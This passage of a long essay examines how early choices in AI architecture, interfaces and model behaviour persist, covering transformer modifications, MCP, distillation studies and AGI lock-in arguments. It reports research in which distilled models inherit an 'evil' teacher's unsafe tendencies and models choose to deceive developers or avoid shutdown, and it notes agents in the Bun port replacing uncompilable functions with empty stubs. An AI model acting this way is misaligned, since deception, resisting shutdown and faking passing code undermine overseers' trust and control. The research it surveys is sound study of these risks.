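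The combination may have lasted because it is hard to improve. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained a Llama-style model of 1.2 billion parameters and compared it with 19 modified versions. Only two were clearly better under a strict statistical test. The better one raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 49.2%. The other moved normalisation back to after the feed-forward step, as in 2017, and all three attempts to train it at 3 billion parameters failed. A 2021 study of more than 40 earlier modifications had reached a similar conclusion.

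However, Zhao and colleagues trained every version with the same settings, which probably favours the established design. One of the failures was hyper-connections, a method that gives information more routes between layers. It lowered the score at 1.2 billion parameters, and training could not be completed at 3 billion. DeepSeek also found the method unstable, but added a mathematical constraint that stops signals from growing as they pass through the layers, and used the revised method in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. As with Cowan's nuclear reactors, a new design can look worse than it is because it has had less development.

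### How far other designs have displaced full attention

Full attention suited the short sentences of 2017. The work in an attention layer is proportional to *n*²*d*, where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is how many numbers represent each token. In the older recurrent layer, which keeps a running summary of the text, the work is proportional to *nd*², so the ratio of attention's work to recurrence's is *n*/*d*. In the first transformer, *d* was 512, so attention needed about a tenth as much work as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has a *d* of 7,168, so full attention would need about 140 times as much work as a recurrent layer for a text of a million tokens.

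DeepSeek therefore replaced it with two kinds of attention that need less computation and memory, in alternating layers. One merges the keys and values of every 4 tokens into a single entry, which leaves 250,000 entries for a million tokens, and then selects the 1,024 most relevant. The other merges every 128 tokens and uses all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. Both also use the latest 128 tokens unmerged. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the new model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor at a million tokens, and 10% as much memory for keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested limiting attention to nearby tokens for very long texts.

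State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, go further and bring back the running summary, in a form that computers can train in parallel. The computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the text. But a summary of fixed size can lose exact details, such as a name from an early page, so developers often combine state-space layers with attention. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra, which *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) cites, are hybrids of Mamba and the transformer. These hybrids use fewer attention layers but still keep some, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) still describes the transformer as the dominant design.

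Diffusion language models revise many tokens at once over several rounds instead of writing them in order. They remain a small minority, and most use a transformer to make the revisions, so they challenge the practice of generating tokens in order much more than the use of attention.

### The hardware lottery

One explanation for the transformer's success is that it suited the available chips. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it fits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at the large matrix multiplications neural networks need. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores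 to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The transformer's designers considered two ways to compare queries with keys, which in theory needed similar amounts of work. They chose multiplication because highly optimised code for it already existed, which made it much faster in practice. The transformer's larger advantage, that it can process all tokens in parallel, would also have been of little use on a machine that did one thing at a time.

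A company that can pay for its own software can evidently leave Nvidia's CUDA, which programmers have used since 2007 to run general calculations on the company's graphics chips. CUDA is often cited as a case of lock-in because so much AI software depends on it, but Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. DeepSeek tested its method for distributing experts across chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, although the version it released is for CUDA. Zhao and colleagues obtained almost identical baseline scores on an Nvidia chip and an unnamed accelerator. The switching cost is much higher for a small laboratory, which relies on other people's software.

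Models trained on other chips, such as TPUs, are evidence against lock-in to Nvidia, but not against Hooker's argument. TPUs are also built for matrix multiplication, so they favour the same kinds of model. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on both graphics chips and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could also lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. Text diffusion is a weaker example, because a diffusion model built on a transformer can use the same chips efficiently.

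Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues offers a partial test. The computation their modified models needed per training step was within 0.13% of the baseline's, so an unsuitable chip is unlikely to explain why most of them did no better. But Zhao and colleagues tested only variations on the transformer, and the ideas most likely to have failed because of hardware are those that depart from it.

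Models also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can shape hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available. In its report, DeepSeek makes requests to chipmakers about power and communication between chips, and proposes replacing SwiGLU with a function that avoids exponentials and division, which slow down the chip. Chipmakers respond slowly, because a new generation typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop when Hooker was writing. She adds that a chip makes money only if its intended use lasts for more than three years, which gives chipmakers a reason to design for models that are already popular.

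Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, extends the idea to software production. In her "software engineering lottery", the skills, tools and tests that companies already have influence which kinds of AI programming system succeed. A company that builds its working methods around one supplier's AI may find it expensive to switch to another, although AI that can rewrite software may reduce that cost. Schieferdecker bases this mainly on research into cloud computing and does not measure how often companies switch AI suppliers.

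### Formats that several companies share

In March 2023 OpenAI introduced a format for requests to its chat models. A request contains a list of messages, each labelled with the role of its sender. Many programmers wrote software for this format, so rivals including Google and DeepSeek made their models accept it. A programmer can therefore try a rival's model by changing little more than a web address, a password and the model's name. The shared format makes each supplier easier to replace, but it also gives every new supplier a reason to support it.

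In March 2025 OpenAI introduced a successor format, Responses, and recommended it for new projects, but it kept the older format because so much software used it. This installed base is growing quickly. According to GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, more than 1.1 million public software projects use a programming library for language models, 178% more than a year earlier, though that figure covers libraries from all suppliers. Even so, chat formats are much easier to work around than railway gauges, because a short program can translate one list of messages into another.

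The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI applications to outside data and tools, such as a calendar or a company database. Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 applications to 1,000 tools would take up to 10,000 separate connectors. With one, each application and tool implements the protocol once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 (ERP Today, *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation*).

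On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. By then ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Anthropic also counted more than 10,000 active public servers offering tools through MCP, and over 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's programming libraries. Automated systems download such libraries repeatedly, so the number of users is far smaller.

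Rivals may have found it easier to adopt MCP because it is free and no single company now owns it. Some companies have more influence than others over the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for a say in the foundation's strategy, its budget and the approval of new projects. The foundation announced 97 new members in 2026. Anthropic says that MCP's existing maintainers still run the protocol itself. MCP has not ossified as TCP did, and a November 2025 revision added several features, including support for long-running tasks.

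An earlier attempt at the same problem, OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, failed. Plugins, announced in March 2023, let the chatbot use outside services such as travel booking. OpenAI closed them in April 2024, after introducing customised versions of ChatGPT that could also connect to outside services. Developers who had built plugins had to rebuild or abandon them. ChatGPT plugins count as never dominant, while OpenAI's chat format and MCP have so far been kept.

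### Whether shared choices last longer

The record is consistent with the expected pattern. Developers have replaced most of the transformer's original parts, while two of the three shared interfaces are still in use. OpenAI could end the third, ChatGPT plugins, by itself because it controlled the only product that ran them. But three interfaces are a small sample, and byte-pair encoding has lasted even though any developer could drop it from its next model.

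The boundary between internal and shared choices is also not always clear, because an internal choice becomes a shared one when other people's tools start to depend on it. Many companies that run language models use a method called PagedAttention to manage the memory for keys and values. DeepSeek's new attention did not fit the method's assumptions, so the company had to design its own system, and anyone else who wants to run the model needs software that can handle the new attention. Even a model with a new design can inherit behaviour from text that older models wrote.

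Shared interfaces such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are too new to show whether they will last. MCP is less than two years old, and even a format with a 20% chance of being replaced each year would have a 64% chance of surviving its first two years. The evidence about models' internal parts is stronger, because developers train new models every year or so and can reconsider the design each time. They have therefore had many more chances to replace the surviving parts than railway operators would have to change a gauge in the same period.

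Nine years is still a short time by the standards of other technologies. Engineers had not yet specified IPv6 nine years after the ARPANET adopted IPv4, and the typing schools that made QWERTY so hard to replace were not yet teaching touch typing nine years after Remington began selling Sholes's typewriter.

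## Whether the behaviour chosen for early AI models carries over to later ones

While AI developers were replacing most of the transformer's parts, they were also deciding how their models should treat people, for example when to refuse a request and whether to admit uncertainty. Researchers at Anthropic made one of the earliest sets of these design choices the year before ChatGPT appeared. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. They picked these words because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want from such a system.

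### From 14 invented conversations to a written specification

A language model that has only learned to predict text has no settled character, because it continues whatever it is given. Askell and colleagues therefore began each conversation with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 fictional exchanges between a person and a helpful AI, and the model carried on in the same manner. Two of the researchers had written the exchanges ad hoc, before the team had any tests to evaluate them. None of the exchanges showed the AI refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The researchers also trained this character into a model so that it no longer needed the prompt.

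The following year, Anthropic hired people to compare pairs of responses and choose the more helpful and honest one, while others tried to provoke the assistant into harmful replies. Anthropic trained a second model to predict people's choices and used its predictions as rewards for training the assistant, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

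Developers now also publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave. OpenAI released its first draft on 8 May 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*. Two commentaries, *On OpenAI's Model Spec* and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, list rules from the 2024 and 2025 versions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the version in use in March 2026.

| | Anthropic's researchers, 2021 | OpenAI, 2024–25 | OpenAI, March 2026 |
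|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Ask for the missing details | Ask clarifying questions when necessary | When carrying out a task independently, fill in details but limit side effects |
| Honesty | Give accurate information and be right 80% of the time when claiming 80% confidence | Express uncertainty; do not lie | Be truthful unless someone explicitly asks for something else |
| Dangerous request | Refuse politely | Do not facilitate illicit behaviour | Refuse, whatever the user or developer wants |

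The general aims have lasted. Anthropic in 2021 and OpenAI in 2026 both used help with building a bomb as an example of a dangerous request. The details have changed more. Models now carry out long tasks without supervision, so they cannot stop to ask about everything. OpenAI has also added rules for images and sound, for autonomous agents and for users under 18.

This continuity is only weak evidence that the 2021 choice influenced the later ones. A company selling an assistant would want it to be useful, accurate and unwilling to help build bombs whatever Anthropic's researchers had written, so the contingency of these aims is probably low. Contingency is higher for how a model should act when the aims conflict, and developers have handled this differently. Askell and colleagues left it to a compromise in each case. OpenAI uses a "chain of command", in which the instruction with the higher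 authority takes precedence, and does not want its models to decide for themselves what would benefit humanity. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and less on rules.

There are four main ways in which an early model's behaviour could still reach later ones:

- Developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote, or that people wrote about them.
- Companies get used to their own specifications and find them costly to rewrite.
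- Users, and programmers who build on the models, come to expect certain behaviour.
- The public comes to regard some behaviour as normal and objects when it changes.

### What a model picks up from an older model's text

Developers often have an existing model, the teacher, solve problems and then train a new model, the student, on the correct solutions. This is called distillation. The developers select the solutions for correctness, but the solutions may also carry other tendencies of the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's preferences could pass to a student through data unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning.

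Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, measured how the amount of training data affects whether a student model picks up its teacher's traits. For each of 16 animals, they gave a teacher model that animal as its favourite, had it write only numbers, and trained a student model on those numbers. The student's preference for the teacher's favourite stood out from all the alternatives in only 2 of the 16 cases with 1,000 examples, and in 14 with 40,000. With small samples, the student often favoured a similar animal instead, such as lions when the teacher favoured tigers.

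Worse traits also transferred this way. Dong and colleagues instructed one teacher to be evil and trained students on filtered data unrelated to that trait. The students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test questions after 10,000 examples and to 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control.

When one language model is trained on another's outputs, only part of a trait carries over. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the behaviour of two teacher models and trained student models on harmless data from them. Students picked up 25–32% of the change from one teacher, once the change was strong enough, and up to 61% from the other. If each generation of models passed on 32% of a trait and nothing else reinforced it, about 3% would remain after three generations, compared with about 23% if each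 passed on 61%.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transfer was reliable mainly when teacher and student had the same base model, meaning the model before its final training. This is probably because a student that starts as a near-copy of its teacher stores information in the same way, so learning to reproduce the teacher's numbers also pulls its other parameters towards the teacher's. A student with a different base model can learn the same numbers by changing quite different parameters. Dong and colleagues also found that transfer between model families was noisier.

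Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that a tendency can pass from one base model to another through ordinary answers to science questions. A trait may therefore survive when a company trains a new model from scratch, which would be unlikely if transfer needed a shared base model. Tang and Yen made two versions of the same teacher model. In test scenarios where an AI manager had to choose between meeting its business goal and avoiding a risk of harm to people, one version avoided the harm 25% of the time and the other 56%. Both versions then answered the same science questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that both had answered correctly. The answers contained no harmful requests or refusals.

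Students with other base models still came to behave like their teachers. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 31% of the time after learning from the first teacher and 59% after learning from the second. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 28% and 52%. The effect remained when another model rewrote the answers. Much of it came from about 2% of the words and word pieces, at points where the two teachers would have continued differently. When Tang and Yen excluded these from training, the gap between Granite's two versions fell from 23 to 10 percentage points, and Qwen's fell from 28 to 20. However, a second pair of teachers, built from a different model, influenced students less and hardly influenced Granite at all.

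Companies do not release a model straight after distillation. Tang and Yen therefore gave some students preference training, in which a model sees two responses to the same request and learns to favour the better one. This table shows how often the students avoided harm:

| Student | Teacher | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unmodified | 46% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31% | 39% |
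| Granite-4.1-8B | Unmodified | 45% | 73% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28% | 66% |

The teacher's influence survived in both Granite and Qwen, but it mattered more in Qwen. Preference training improved Granite's behaviour by more than twice as much as the harm-accepting teacher had worsened it, but did not make up for the damage in Qwen. Safety training in which the students imitated example answers backfired, leaving all four students avoiding harm less than 8% of the time. Later training can clearly affect a model's behaviour more than what it inherited does, though not always in the way the developer wants.

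### What a model picks up from text about AI

New models also train on web pages about earlier models and on copied conversations with them. This is presumably why some companies' models have wrongly claimed to be ChatGPT.

To test how much such text matters, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models from scratch that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, where one action was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most of the text about AI lowered the rate to 31%. Adding invented stories, articles and papers about AI systems that behaved well, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. Adding similar material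 about AI systems that behaved badly raised it to 51%.

All the models then went through the same post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to act as an assistant, and much of the benefit survived. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. In this test, even the model trained on added material about badly behaved AI ended up choosing misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one.

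These results are better evidence that training text influences behaviour than that early influences are hard to remove. Tice and colleagues also added the favourable text only in the last 1% of training before post-training. After post-training, that model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such text throughout. A developer who dislikes what a model has learned can therefore do a lot to correct it late in training. But the models were small, the tests offered only two options, and post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use, so the effects could be larger or smaller in a commercial model.

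### Company habits

A specification can be hard to rewrite because so many people had to agree to it. According to OpenAI, dozens of employees have written parts of the Model Spec, and people from many departments approve each final version. The first draft was partly a record of documents the company was already using. OpenAI has since built tests around the specification, and it would have to revise those tests along with the rules. Caution is another reason to keep the existing text. A company has seen how its current rules work in a huge number of conversations, while a new rule may cause problems that nobody has thought of.

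These are good reasons to expect small changes instead of a fresh start, but revisions have still been frequent. OpenAI aims for its Model Spec to describe behaviour "0-3 months ahead of the present" and revised it substantially between 2024 and 2026. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes OpenAI's plan to publish new versions regularly without announcing each one. Anthropic also expects its constitution to change in important ways, and has said it may later make Claude less deferential to human control.

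Some rules become unnecessary as models improve. OpenAI once advised its models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, but newer models learn in training to do this without being told. Other rules were written for problems that remain. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules already ranked them by who could override them, and OpenAI still used this ranking in 2026. The companies' descriptions of their own plans cannot show how much habit keeps them from changing their rules. To learn that, someone would have to count the changes that employees proposed and the company rejected, and find out why it rejected them.

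### What users come to expect

People form habits with chatbots quickly. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. People kept bringing new tasks, but after about five conversations most had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request.

People tended to reuse phrasing from their early messages. Among those who wrote "please" in at least one of their first five opening messages, 29% of later opening messages contained it, compared with 2.5% among everyone else. The ratio between these two rates ranged from 5.7 to 49.4 for the 13 expressions that Zhu and colleagues chose, compared with 2.2 for a random letter of the alphabet.

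This does not prove that people's first attempts caused their later habits, since a polite person will write "please" both early and late. Zhu and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for differences between people and still found a strong association. But whether someone used a word early on is one of those differences, so the model cannot fully separate the effect of early use from that of a lasting personal tendency.

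Even if first attempts do form habits, the effect is weaker than the one that protected QWERTY. Users settled on different phrasing, with no sign of a common standard, and nobody benefits when a stranger phrases requests the same way. The 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 also began to vary their phrasing again, about as much as new users do.

Users can also become attached to a model's manner. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it abruptly withdrew GPT-4o, an earlier model that many people found warm and effusive. OpenAI presented the new model as better and less inclined to flatter. According to Zhu and colleagues, users complained that their usual prompts worked less well, and some felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back but later retired it, so its users only delayed the change.

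A user's history with one company's model makes it harder to move to another's. *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, an online essay, describes moving a half-finished project from Claude to an OpenAI model without difficulty, because the files described everything that had been done. The working relationship the writer had built up with Claude over many sessions was harder to transfer. A set of instructions he and Claude had developed together worked less well for his colleagues, who lacked the same background. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a well-documented project is easier to move than a long history of use.

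Programmers have a different reason to want new models to behave like old ones. Their software may depend on a model refusing certain requests or answering in a certain style, just as it depends on a shared message format. If a new model stopped refusing harmful requests, a company that had relied on those refusals might have to add its own filter.

### What the public comes to regard as normal

Suppose people know that the main chatbots do not favour their makers or the government of the day. A company that changed this, or a government that demanded the change, would be breaking a known standard, and customers and voters could object. Without such a standard, the same change might pass unnoticed.

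OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. Breaking the promise would be embarrassing, but OpenAI could withdraw it.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows the strength and limits of public norms. According to *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, early testers found that Grok's political answers were left of centre, close to ChatGPT's. Musk said xAI would move them, and over several updates they came to match his own posts. Public opinion did not stop this. But when Grok called itself "MechaHitler", members of Congress from both parties wrote to complain, and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, condemned it. The public seems to have reacted much more strongly to an extreme outburst than to a gradual shift.

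Of the four kinds of persistence, this one has the weakest evidence. The evidence consists of a few episodes, and nobody has measured how much public expectations restrain developers.

### Whether competition removes early choices

Competition might change an early model's behaviour even if nothing else did. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that a model's character, meaning its stable tendencies in situations with an ethical side, will have a large effect on society. The main objection, in their view, is that companies seeking profits, satisfied users and government contracts may all have to offer similar characters or let each customer choose one. Users can also override a model's character through instructions or further training, and a person determined to seize power by unethical means would probably ignore an AI's objections.

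MacAskill and Davidson accept that this narrows the range of possible characters, but doubt that it leaves only one. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ noticeably, and all have customers. Many users also have only a vague idea of what they want. Someone who asks for help deciding how to vote, for example, might be content with any of several quite different kinds of answer.

They add that competition hardly affects what a model does in rare situations. Constitutional crises, for example, are so uncommon that no company gains or loses many customers because of how its model would behave in one. A company could therefore choose better behaviour for such cases at almost no cost.

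These replies support the claim that developers have a real choice, but they do not show that the choice will last. If the market lets a company give its model either of two characters this year, it may also let the company switch to the other next year.

The argument from path dependence is that early choices could last because the public does not yet have firm views on how AI should behave, and may form them from the first models it uses. People used to models with ethical commitments might be horrified by one that helped with any request that was legal, while people used to obedient tools might resent one that objected. Companies would then build what their customers expected, so either kind of model could become the norm and remain so. Employees' resistance to change, existing training data and the use of current models to develop new ones could also make early choices last.

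The behaviour chosen for early AI models could plausibly carry over to later ones, but the evidence for this also counts against it. MacAskill and Davidson argue that opinion is easy to influence while people have thought little about a subject, and mention past changes in attitudes to nuclear power and the pesticide DDT. But those changes also show that the public can turn against a technology it once accepted. For an early norm to last, opinion would have to be easy to influence now and become much harder to influence later.

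MacAskill and Davidson themselves expect governments to intervene once AI becomes powerful enough to threaten them. No government will want a model that would help overthrow it. Any such rules may replace the behaviour that developers chose, even if users have become used to it.

### Which behaviours are easy or hard to change

Developers can most easily change behaviour that is specific and easy to test, because they can write examples of the new behaviour, train on them and check the result. In Tang and Yen's experiments, preference training cut the share of harmful requests Qwen complied with from 21% to 7% on one standard test, when Qwen's teacher was the unmodified model. Grok's political answers and the old advice about showing working are also specific and easy to test.

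Popular mannerisms are harder to change because users complain, although OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o anyway. Changes that break other companies' software are likely to meet more organised resistance. Both obstacles are commercial, and a company willing to lose some customers can overcome them.

The hardest behaviour to change may be a general tendency that nobody has noticed. The students in Tang and Yen's experiments differed widely in how they weighed business goals against human harm, but did not differ consistently on standard tests of whether they refused harmful requests. A developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to retrain the students that accepted harm, or to stop using their answers to train the next model. A small trial might also have missed the problem, since Dong and colleagues found that some traits become clear only with tens of thousands of examples.

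## Whether advanced AI would make early choices harder or easier to undo

Today, developers can retrain or retire a model when they notice a fault in it. Predictions about whether early choices will become permanent mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Such AI could design its own successors, rewrite the world's software or run a government. Nobody has built it, so claims about how it would affect early choices are based on argument and analogy rather than measurement.

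### How AI compares with keyboards, gauges and IPv4

Five features made older designs easier or harder to change. The table compares three of those designs with AI interfaces, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and with AI behaviour, such as when a model refuses a request. The judgements about AI are rough and apply to 2026.

| | QWERTY | Railway gauge | IPv4 | AI interfaces | AI behaviour |
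|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties who must agree to a change | Typists, teachers and employers | All connected railways | Nearly everyone online | Makers of applications and tools | One developer |
| Retraining or rebuilding cost | Weeks of practice per typist | High | Low for most sites, high in total | Low | Low for a known behaviour, uncertain for an unnoticed one |
| Network effects | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
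| Foresight at the time of choice | Little | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| Running old and new together | Easy for machines, hard for typists | Hard | Possible, but for decades | Easy | Easy |

AI interfaces resemble IPv4 in that they have network effects and many parties would have to act to replace them. A company that stopped supporting MCP would cut its product off from thousands of tools. But the formats are easy to translate, and an application can support two at once. Anthropic also showed some foresight by offering MCP as a common standard from the start, whereas few early railway promoters expected their lines to meet. Still, nobody knows what people will want to connect to AI in twenty years.

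A developer can change its own model's behaviour without anyone's permission, and most customers don't benefit from other people's models behaving the same way. Companies can also offer old and new models side by side, as OpenAI did when it brought back GPT-4o. It is harder to judge how difficult changing a model's behaviour is, because developers can only correct a tendency they have noticed.

Developers think more about how their models will behave in future than Sholes seems to have thought about the future of his keyboard, but they cannot yet tell which tendencies a model will pass on. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and policy choices that leave durable traces in later models. His examples include the choice of training text and the ranking of whose instructions a model follows. He does not measure how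 long such traces last. He also expects differences in regulation to prevent full global standardisation, which would leave several kinds of AI behaviour in use.

By these criteria, AI behaviour should be the easiest of the five to change. It also fits David's three conditions for lock-in less well than the others do.

### What happens when rewriting becomes cheap

AI may also make older software easier to change. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in a language called Zig, but it had frequent memory errors, and he wanted to move it to Rust, a language that catches many such errors before the program runs. He estimated that doing this by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other improvements, so he would never have attempted it.

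In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that AI agents supervised by one engineer rewrote Bun's 535,496 lines of code in Rust in 11 days. The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used, so he has an interest in the result.

Up to 64 agents worked at a time. One agent wrote or corrected some code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their suggestions. Sumner watched and changed the instructions when the process failed, for example when agents substituted empty functions for ones that would not compile. The Rust version eventually passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes over a million checks. It still introduced 19 known faults, mostly where similar-looking code meant different things in the two languages, and the team has since fixed them.

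Sumner says that until very recently, a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto drew a broader conclusion in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes: "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so." Willison later found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which supports Sumner's statement that the new version of Bun is already in everyday use.

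The port is much weaker evidence about standards that many parties share. A programming language is an internal choice, so nobody outside the team had to agree to the change. Sumner also deliberately kept the program's behaviour the same, so the port changed none of the standards that connect Bun to other software. The Rust version still has to run JavaScript, handle HTTP and match the behaviour of Node.js, an older program that does a similar job.

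Bun also had the unusual advantage of tests that worked equally well for either language and gave the agents a million known answers to match. Nobody has a comparable list of correct answers for how an AI model should behave in a constitutional crisis.

Cheaper rewriting should still make some shared standards easier to replace. Suppose a new format would be worth $150 to each company if all of them adopted it, and nothing otherwise. If adoption costs $100, a company should go ahead only if it sees at least a 67% chance that the others will follow. If AI cuts the cost to $10, a 7% chance is enough. However, this assumes the company can keep using the old format in the meantime. A website that drops IPv4 loses the visitors who still depend on it, however little the programming costs. Cheaper rewriting also does little for standards such as railway gauges, where most of the cost of a change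 is physical work.

AI could help old standards survive. If an AI agent can write a translator between two formats in minutes, companies have less reason to agree on a better format, just as network address translation reduced the pressure to leave IPv4. Companies may then work around more early choices instead of replacing them.

### How a specification could survive because nobody has time to revise it

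Rewriting a model specification costs little compared with training a model, so expense is unlikely to keep a specification in place, but a shortage of human attention might. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill says he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace, will begin within ten years.

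A company that releases one model a year and takes three months to revise its specification can revise it up to four times between models. If AI systems begin producing a new model every two weeks while people still need three months for each revision, about six models will appear during one revision. All six will follow the old specification by default, because the automated process needs some description of good behaviour and the old one is already available.

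The same speed would wear away tendencies that pass from model to model only through training data. Even if each generation passed on 61% of a tendency, the highest share König and colleagues found, less than 1/300,000 of it would remain after a year (26 generations) unless something reinforced it.

A written specification can be passed on without loss, because every generation of AI systems can train on exactly the same words. But AI systems would also interpret those words, write the training examples and grade the results. A slight change in how they understood "harm", for example, could grow over 26 generations even though the text stayed the same.

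A company could prevent this by refusing to train the next model until people had reviewed the last one. It would then fall about six models behind a rival that did not wait, so the argument depends heavily on competition. AI could also speed up revisions by drafting changes and testing them on simulated users. A specification that survived such a rapid period might have lasted only a few years, and something else would have to keep it in place after people had time to reconsider.

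### How AI could enforce a choice indefinitely

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI could make early choices harder to undo. In his main example, a dominant power, which could be a country, a company or a world government, wants to keep a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. Police and military robots also obey the constitution, and they stop anyone from building disloyal robots. The dominant power keeps copies of the AGI in several places in case of accidents. As later versions learn and change, it can load the original to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

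He draws on *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which examines the technical side in more detail. The paper uses "lock-in" for an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some feature of the long-term future. This is broader than lock-in through switching costs, since it includes cases where a ruler could easily change the law but never will.

The argument starts from the fact that computers can copy information exactly. Suppose an institution stores three copies of a file and compares them once a year, correcting any digit on which one copy disagrees with the other two. If each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a year, the chance that at least two go wrong in the same year is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance that the majority is wrong falls to about one in 100 quadrillion. The errors have to be independent, so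 the copies need to be far enough apart that no single accident can destroy them all.

A text can survive for centuries, but once its authors die, nobody can ask them how it applies to a new situation. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could solve this by storing an artificial mind that understands what the founders wanted.

Exact storage does not stop a working AI system's goals from drifting as it learns. The institution could limit drift by resetting its systems often and having fresh copies supervise experienced ones. It could also put difficult decisions to many copies that had heard the evidence in different orders. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could keep them from encountering it or, in the extreme case, halt philosophical and technological progress.

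All of this assumes that developers can give an AGI the intended goal, which is still an unsolved problem. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and resisting outside threats solid, but they are somewhat less certain of their arguments about goals. They claim that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's powers supported it, not that anyone is likely to build one.

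Past regimes fell to invasion, revolt, the death of their leaders or social changes that followed new technology. MacAskill expects AGI to weaken all of these threats. Digital rulers would not age, and loyal robots would not join a rebellion. New technology would stop upsetting the existing order once nearly everything had been invented. However, Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

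The institution could extend its security in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who can count on ten years in power, use them to secure another 20, and then another 40. Even with a 10% risk of losing power in each period, the leaders would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. A constant risk of 1% a year would almost certainly end their rule within 1,000 years. If the risk per period also halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, they would have an 81% chance of never losing power. But both calculations with lengthening periods assume that the yearly risk keeps falling, and ten secure years may not be enough to obtain 20 more.

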